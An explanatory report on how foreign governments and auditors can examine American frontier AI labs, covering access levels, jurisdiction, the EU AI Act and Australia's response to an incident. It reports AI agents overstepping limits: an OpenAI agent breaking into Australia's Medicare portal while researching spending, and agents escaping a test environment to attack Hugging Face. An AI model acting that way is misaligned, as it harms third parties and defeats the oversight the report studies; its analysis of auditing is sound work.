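# Non-U.S. Oversight of American Frontier AI Models

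## What does it mean for a non-U.S. body to audit an American AI lab?

Non-U.S. oversight of American frontier AI models is the examination of those models, and the companies that build them, by foreign governments, international bodies or private auditors from outside the United States. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes any model that trails the best one by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests.

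A handful of American companies build most of these models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, from Google DeepMind), xAI (Grok) and Meta. People in the field call them labs, although they are businesses with customers around the world. They usually keep their most capable models on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. An outsider who wants more access than a customer has therefore needs the company's consent or a law that compels access. Some developers, including Meta, have also released models that anyone can download. Auditors can study those without permission, so the dispute over foreign access mostly concerns models that can't be downloaded.

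### What there is to inspect

A developer trains a model by running a very large amount of text, images and other material (the training data) through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. The source code is the instructions that engineers write, including the software that trains the model, runs it and connects it to other tools. Safeguards are measures to keep the model from causing harm. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add separate filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and watch for suspicious patterns of use.

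Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its developer, and without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the U.S. research organisation RAND, explains why this makes the weights a thief's main target. Rebuilding a frontier model from scratch requires the computing power, data and techniques that went into it. Reports at the time put the training cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) and enough computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). These prices are out of date, but running a stolen model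 is still much cheaper than building one.

A leak of ordinary code gives away much less than a leak of model weights, as an accident at Anthropic in March 2026 shows. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. The files contained the software around the model, which instructs it how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. A competitor could study them to improve its own product. The leak did not include the weights, so nobody could use the files to run Claude independently of Anthropic.

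A foreign auditor who never touches a model's weights could still learn trade secrets by interviewing engineers. Weights fill terabytes and sit on servers that a company can guard, but an engineer may be able to explain a valuable technique in one conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, about every eight months, such advances halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

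### Four activities that need different permissions

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as how much help it would give somebody planning a cyberattack. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the institute had less than a week to do this.

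An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims against a stated standard. It may include evaluations, but it also draws on documents, interviews and security reviews, because many of the claims are about the company rather than its models. If a lab promises that only a few employees can access the weights, questioning the model can't test that promise. One of the closest examples so far is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might carry out sabotage. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's methods and evidence, but only for this one kind of risk. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

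An investigation establishes what happened in a particular event and why. The Claude Code leak would have been a suitable subject. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that somebody had apparently taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic said that nobody had bypassed them. To determine which account is correct, an investigator would need access to the release records and the people involved, because new tests of Claude would not show what happened.

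A government may also want a frontier model for its own cyber defence. Anthropic has said that its Opus models can find previously unknown software flaws autonomously. A national cyber agency could run such a model on the software in its country's hospitals and repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. The agency would be a privileged customer, but it could still have no oversight of Anthropic, because using the model this way would teach it very little about whether the company keeps its promises.

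### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on what the company, or the law, lets it see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety policies, internal test results, descriptions of training data and safeguards | Do the company's own results support its public claims? |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | How does the model behave for an ordinary user? |
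| Black-box with safeguards switched off | The same, on a version without refusal training or filters | What could the model do for somebody who got past the safeguards? |
| White-box | The ability to inspect or modify the weights and internal workings | Does the model have abilities or faults that ordinary questions miss? |
| On-site access to staff and records | Interviews, meetings, logs, board minutes | Does the company do what its policies say? |

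An auditor may want to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If the auditor sees only the company's documents about its own tests, it must trust that the company chose good tests and reported them fully. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the model directly. A refusal shows that the safeguards held against that wording, but not whether the model could have given a useful answer. Testing a version with the safeguards off removes much of that doubt.

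Plain questions may fail to bring out some of a model's abilities. An auditor with white-box access can fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of chosen examples, to see whether a dangerous skill appears. The auditor can also look for internal patterns that accompany deception. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.

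Even complete access to a model's weights gives auditors no information about the people who decide how to use it. Auditors can learn from staff and records who has the authority to switch off a filter, or whether managers overruled a warning. Brundage and colleagues give an example from aviation. The U.S. regulator had let certain Boeing employees represent its interests inside the company, and 39 percent of them said in internal surveys that they perceived "undue pressure" from management, a problem that a test flight would not have revealed.

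### The argument about black-box testing

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the case for deeper access that later authors build on. As far as the public knew at the time, outside testers of the leading closed models had black-box access and a little documentation. The paper's main objection to black-box testing is that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off). They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

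White-box access helps because the tester can calculate which changes to an input are likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They also describe a compromise in which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. Other proposals for auditing a model without exposing its weights use protected areas on chips or cryptographic proofs.

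There is also a reasonable case for black-box testing, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more carefully that black-box testing shows how a system behaves in practice, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper treats such testing as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

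A tester who gets a model to produce working attack code has shown that the model can do it, whatever the level of access. If the tester fails, the strength of the evidence depends on how much access they had and how hard they tried. Black-box access may therefore be enough for a foreign government that wants to show that a model is dangerous, but a government that wants to assure its citizens that a model is safe will probably need more.

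Later work also considers how much time and information testers get. Charnock and colleagues treat both as separate from access to the model, because a tester with generous technical access may not get far in three days. They write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 working days is considered adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that question-and-answer testing had missed.

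Brundage and colleagues focus on auditing the company rather than the model. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. One obstacle to reaching that level is confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system and training run. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now.

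These papers are not fully independent of one another. Casper is a co-author of both of the 2026 papers, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test models and would presumably do more business if audits became common. Their account of current practice is still useful, because it is so modest. The deepest access they knew of in January 2026 consisted of:

- tests through an interface, including on versions with safeguards removed
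- a view of the model's written reasoning
- limited non-public documentation
- private assurances from companies on specific points
- one staff interview.

By the definition above, that is evaluation with some elements of an audit. The terms used to describe access can obscure this. Charnock and colleagues count a version without refusal training as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. A claim that a foreign body "had access" to a model therefore means little without details of which version it tested, for how long and with what documents.

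### Who might do the auditing

U.S. agencies test models too. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the White House was also considering a review of new models before release, possibly under the National Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence.

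Five kinds of auditor are possible outside the U.S. government. Foreign regulators have legal powers, and the main example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act on providers of general-purpose models. Foreign testing institutes such as UK AISI have technical staff but need the companies' agreement. Private auditors include Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and METR, although METR is American and would count as a foreign check only if a foreign government relied on its work. Groups of states could test together, starting with the government institutes that already work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The fifth possibility is an international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All of them would have to recruit from a small pool, since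 Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations in this field employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

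## What gives a foreign government a claim to oversee an American lab?

A foreign government that wants to examine an American lab needs jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over people, property and events. Under international law, a state may make rules about people and events abroad if it has a genuine connection with them, but it may enforce those rules only on its own territory unless the other state consents. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, describes both principles in its 2018 restatement of U.S. foreign relations law.

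The best-known case on the subject began in 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey, partly because the harm had occurred on a Turkish ship. The judges added that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore. If he had stayed in France, Turkish law could still have covered his conduct, but Turkey could not have arrested him there on its own authority. Later treaties changed the rule for ship collisions, but international law still distinguishes between applying a law to conduct abroad and enforcing it there.

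A foreign government's power over an American lab depends on what the lab has inside that government's country, such as an office, staff, money or paying customers. No foreign government may send inspectors to a lab in the United States on its own authority.

### Four possible grounds

A government may set conditions for products sold in its country, wherever the maker is based. The EU AI Act relies mainly on this claim. A government can demand test results before a sale, fine the company's local subsidiary or, as a last resort, block the service. The company can respond by leaving the market. A rule about products on sale may not cover a model that the lab uses only internally.

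**Effects on the state's territory.** A government may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. American courts did much to develop this idea. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, a federal appeals court held that U.S. antitrust law covered agreements that foreign companies made abroad, if the companies meant to affect American imports and did so. Other governments resented this. In 1976, in response to an American lawsuit over an alleged uranium cartel, Australia passed a law that let its attorney-general stop people from giving evidence to foreign courts. Most states now accept some version of the rule, but they disagree about how large or direct the effect must be. The rule is hard to apply to frontier AI because nearly every country could say that a model might harm it one day, and if a possible harm were enough, nearly every government would have jurisdiction over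 every lab.

An American lab can consent to oversight by letting a foreign government test its models, as labs do with Britain's AI Security Institute, or by accepting testing as a term of a sales contract. The government then has the access the agreement gives it, for as long as the agreement lasts. The company cannot waive American law on the U.S. government's behalf. Foreign officials invited by the company can run tests, but they have no power to seize records or compel anyone to answer questions.

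**A treaty** lets states agree in advance to inspections that would otherwise be unlawful. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors enter nuclear sites on this basis. No comparable treaty exists for AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each party to set up domestic oversight. Existing treaties are more useful for collecting evidence. The United States and Australia belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets police obtain data stored in another member country if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents.

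Treaties can limit oversight too. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each government from demanding source code as a condition of selling software. Regulators can still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser) broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

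OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found it could make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

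| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox |
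| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach, nine days after the email |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the breach and the email, and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. By that account, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell Australia. A duty to report promptly would have shortened only the 30-day delay, because OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely to discover the breach sooner.

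Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. This was probably the hearing's most important admission, because it means Australia depended on OpenAI to report its own breach.

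Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company was able to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government systems, but the committee had no means of its own to check that claim.

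Outsiders can sometimes detect such incidents. The Medicare breach was one of four incidents in May and June that OpenAI confirmed, and Transluce, an AI oversight lab, had flagged three of the four, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's AI agent couldn't find the data it wanted*.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The recommendations are more tentative than some headlines. One asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in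 Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on the official documents.

### What could Australia compel?

Australia had a strong claim to apply its own law to the breach. The server belonged to an Australian agency, so the breach directly affected Australian territory. Australia's criminal code covers unauthorised access to restricted data, even by someone abroad, if the result occurs in Australia.

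Proving an offence would be harder, because prosecutors would have to show that somebody intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI had only asked its agent to research spending. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, seemed to have this gap in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm.

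In September Albanese had warned of legal consequences. The federal police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of news reports by the aggregator HeadTopics, is the source for this account. It also states that the agent broke no current law but gives no source for that claim, so it would be unwise to treat the question as settled.

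OpenAI also had no clear duty to report the breach. Australia's privacy law makes the organisation that held the data responsible for reporting a breach, and both labs acknowledged in October that the decision to notify was theirs, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The table below compares Australia's position in 2026 with what the planned law might change. The last column is partly guesswork, because the government has not yet introduced a bill.

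| What Australia might want | Position in 2026 | Under the planned law |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt notice of a breach | Request only | A legal duty, with penalties |
| Testimony from executives | Parliament can summon people in Australia, but not Altman in California | Probably unchanged |
| The agent's logs | Ask OpenAI, or ask U.S. authorities for help in a criminal case | The regulator might demand them from OpenAI and fine it for refusing |
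| Tests of a model on sale in Australia | Request only | A condition of doing business there |
| Tests of an internal model, like the one in June | Request only | Depends on how parliament defines the law's scope |
| Inspection of offices in California | Only with OpenAI's consent and within U.S. law | Unchanged |

The internal model is the hardest case. OpenAI was not selling it to Australians, so a law that covered only products on the market would not have applied to the incident that prompted the planned safeguards. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the safeguards as applying to companies "operating in Australia", which might be broad enough. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, so it would have something to lose by ignoring an Australian order. But fines may not be much of a threat. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher,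 said these companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

### Should people exposed to a risk have a say in it?

One moral argument for foreign oversight is that a company owes some justification to the people it exposes to a risk. OpenAI's internal tests exposed Australians to a risk they had not agreed to, and they could not vote for the American politicians who regulate the company. Their own government is the obvious body to speak for them, so it should have some say in how OpenAI controls its agents.

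Philosophers call the general idea the all-affected principle. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken literally, it would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. A more practical version gives each party a say in proportion to its exposure. That say could be a right to be told about an incident, a right to see evidence, or a veto over the release of a model. The Medicare breach is good evidence for a right to be told but much weaker evidence for a veto, since the direct harm was minor by the government's own account.

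International law has accepted a modest version of this argument. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farmland in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on how the smelter could operate. The United States was the exposed party. The tribunal had authority because both governments had agreed to arbitrate.

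There are three main replies to the moral argument.

**American voters and courts already hold the labs to account.** OpenAI has to obey American law, and officials enforce it. Bot Mutiny notes that Texas has sued the company over claims about ChatGPT's safety. Foreigners mostly use the same models, so they benefit when this pressure makes a model safer. This argument against foreign oversight is less convincing when the harm falls abroad, because American politicians answer to their own voters. Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, not from any U.S. agency.

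**Many overlapping inspectors would paralyse the labs.** If 30 governments each took the European code's 20 working days, one after another, the testing would last 600 working days, or more than two years. They could work in parallel, but they would need help from the same engineers and would recruit from the same few hundred specialists. This is a strong objection to 30 separate audits, though governments could reduce the burden through mutual recognition of results. It is a weak objection to a duty to report incidents, which takes far less work. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

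**Foreign rules may be disguised industrial policy.** American labs have some reason to worry about this in Australia. Information Age reports that the country's security agencies want American companies to train models locally so that the government can gain "access and influence" over them. The government is also in dispute with the same companies over copyright while seeking investment in data centres, and it could use an inspection as leverage in either negotiation. But Australia has no frontier lab of its own to favour, and a safety rule can be sound even if the government has mixed motives. Better tests are whether the rule treats domestic and foreign companies alike, and whether the regulator demands more information than its safety question requires.

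### Five criteria for a legitimate auditor

These arguments suggest five criteria for judging any proposed auditor, whether it is a government body or a private firm.

1. **Legal authority.** A law, contract or treaty should entitle the auditor to the access it needs. It should also be clear what happens if the lab refuses.

2. **Independence from the lab and from rival firms.** The lab should not be able to influence the findings, and its competitors should not benefit from them. Australia's AI Safety Institute sits within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, so it would need protection from pressure to attract investment or to help local companies.

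3. **Technical competence.** The auditor needs people who can design good tests and recognise when a model or a company is misleading them. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of his government's proposals, "Where are those people in the plan?"

4. **Ability to keep secrets.** An auditor may learn trade secrets, details of security measures or ways to make a model do something dangerous. It needs vetted staff, secure systems and rules about who else in its government may see the material.

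5. **Accountability for its own errors.** An auditor can clear a dangerous model, condemn a safe one or leak what it has learned. The lab and the public need a way to challenge its findings, and somebody must be able to correct or punish its failures. After the Medicare breach, a senator's request led the government to table the correspondence that revealed its own nine-day delay. When the government accepted the review's recommendations in November, it did not publish the review itself, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

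## What can the European Union demand of American labs?

The European Union probably has the strongest legal powers over American labs of any authority outside the United States. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states. The AI Office deals with the labs directly, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI products, such as software that screens job applicants.

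Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models generally exceed.

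Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that the rules cover advanced models on the European market whether the provider is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

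### The enforcement ladder

The Commission normally begins by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. At this step the Commission relies on the lab's own answers, which is a weakness. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

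The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a lab's model itself on either of two grounds: the answers under Article 91 were not enough to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at European level. The second ground does not require an earlier request for information. A warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, is the most likely trigger. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the lab about internal testing and safeguards before requesting access, but it does not have to.

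Under Article 93 the Commission can then tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A lab can sometimes avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

Article 101 allows fines for providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, withhold or falsify information, refuse access for an evaluation, or ignore a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

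| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €60 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion |

The fixed sum therefore matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Actual fines may be much lower, since the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel fines. The 7% of turnover mentioned in some reports, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, applies to other violations of the Act, such as banned AI practices.

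The maximum fine rises with turnover, which partly addresses Toby Walsh's complaint that such companies are too rich to fine. Forcing a model off the market would be a heavier penalty, but it would also hurt the European businesses that rely on the model. Either penalty could bring U.S. retaliation. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google in July 2026, The Next Web reported.

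The European Commission can act before it has finished an investigation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedures, allows interim measures in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage. The Commission can keep a model off the market with only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. A lab might challenge this in court by arguing that the Act authorised the Commission to write procedures, not to give itself a new power.

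### What access can the Commission require?

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It goes well beyond the wording of Article 92, which mentions only programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. The Commission may ask for:

- access through an interface (an API), as a customer would have
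- "internal access", a term that the regulation does not define
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using the model.

Under the regulation, access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". As written, this is much deeper access than any outside testers had in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field.

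Each request must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a lab can't comply by providing an interface too slow to be useful. The Commission may require the lab to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the lab to learn the test questions, but it would also prevent the lab's security team from monitoring some of the most sensitive sessions on its network.

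Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A lab could use this phrase to resist a request for weights if evaluators could answer the same question through an interface. The regulation does not specify whether evaluators may copy weights to machines in Europe or must study them on the lab's own servers. That would depend on the conditions in each decision, and it may be the most important condition for an American company.

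None of this lets European officials enter a building in California. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, but Article 92 covers access to the model and does not mention interviews. If a lab refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it or restrict its business in Europe.

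#### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It will normally publish a call for applicants and may keep a standing list of those it has approved. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts through public procurement.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with other AI providers count too. The rule is sensible but awkward, because much of the relevant experience belongs to organisations that already test models for the labs. Under the regulation, however, such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. The lab can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

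Article 78 of the AI Act and the EU treaty rule on professional secrecy both require experts to keep what they learn confidential. Experts must also have adequate information security throughout their appointment, and the Commission may dismiss them if their security or independence fails. The regulation does not set a technical standard for that security, such as protection against a foreign intelligence service.

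Confidential material could spread further if the Commission moves towards a fine. The accused company has a right to see the evidence, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full, unredacted file, which might contain documents from a rival lab. These advisers must sign confidentiality terms and cannot be employees of the company, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. Competition cases work in much the same way, but few of their files contain anything as valuable as the design of a frontier model.

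### Outside testing under the code of practice

Labs have promised to let outsiders do some of the testing, so the Commission does not have to test every model itself. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes, while Meta declined.

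Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two main exceptions. A lab can skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough for that risk. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. With so few specialists available, labs could end up using the second exception often.

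Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models and try to make them fail, but it does not require them to hire outsiders, although Virkkunen has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. An explanatory passage in the Act refers to internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". A lab that refused outside testing would be breaking the code if it had signed it, but the Commission would still have to show that the lab's own testing was inadequate before finding a violation of the Act.

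The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, a signatory should send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved. After discovering the Medicare breach, OpenAI took about 30 days to tell Australia. A European deadline would not have helped Australia directly, since the report goes to Brussels.

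### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because the legal news service MLex reported the requests on 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

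The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models got questions on safety and security, and about 20 companies got questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security measures, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

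Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it must not give a misleading reply. The title may therefore have confused some recipients. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, with no exception for simple ones.

By then both labs had disclosed attacks by their models. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. At the end of the month, Anthropic revealed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to officials cited by The Indian Express, both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public.

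Accounts of what the Commission did next differ. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the attacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews, said the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests. But Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists that the August requests had gone to all the main companies, and that specific questions about the incidents followed on Friday 6 November. The requests in the October reports were probably the general ones from August.

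The November questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

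Virkkunen said that the labs had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she attributed this to the companies sometimes not knowing what their own agents were doing. This seriously limits Article 91, because a fine for misleading answers gives a lab a reason to be honest but cannot produce records of an attack the lab has not noticed. A European request in the weeks before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach would have turned up nothing about it.

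In November, the Commission was still analysing the answers to its August requests. It had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine. Press reports of an "investigation" are fair in the everyday sense of the word, but formal proceedings towards a fine are a separate legal step.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Hugging Face attack is an awkward first case because the agents were taking part in a test. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company had put an agent into service because it had escaped. His remarks appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),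 a blog post summarising the Euronews article.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in Europe. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This argument resembles the effects principle in international law, which can show that the EU was entitled to pass a law about escaped agents. Whether the EU did pass one depends on the wording of the Act.

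That wording gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as its sale or use. Another passage exempts a model that a company uses purely internally, but only if this does not affect people's rights. The exemption in Article 2 also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave.

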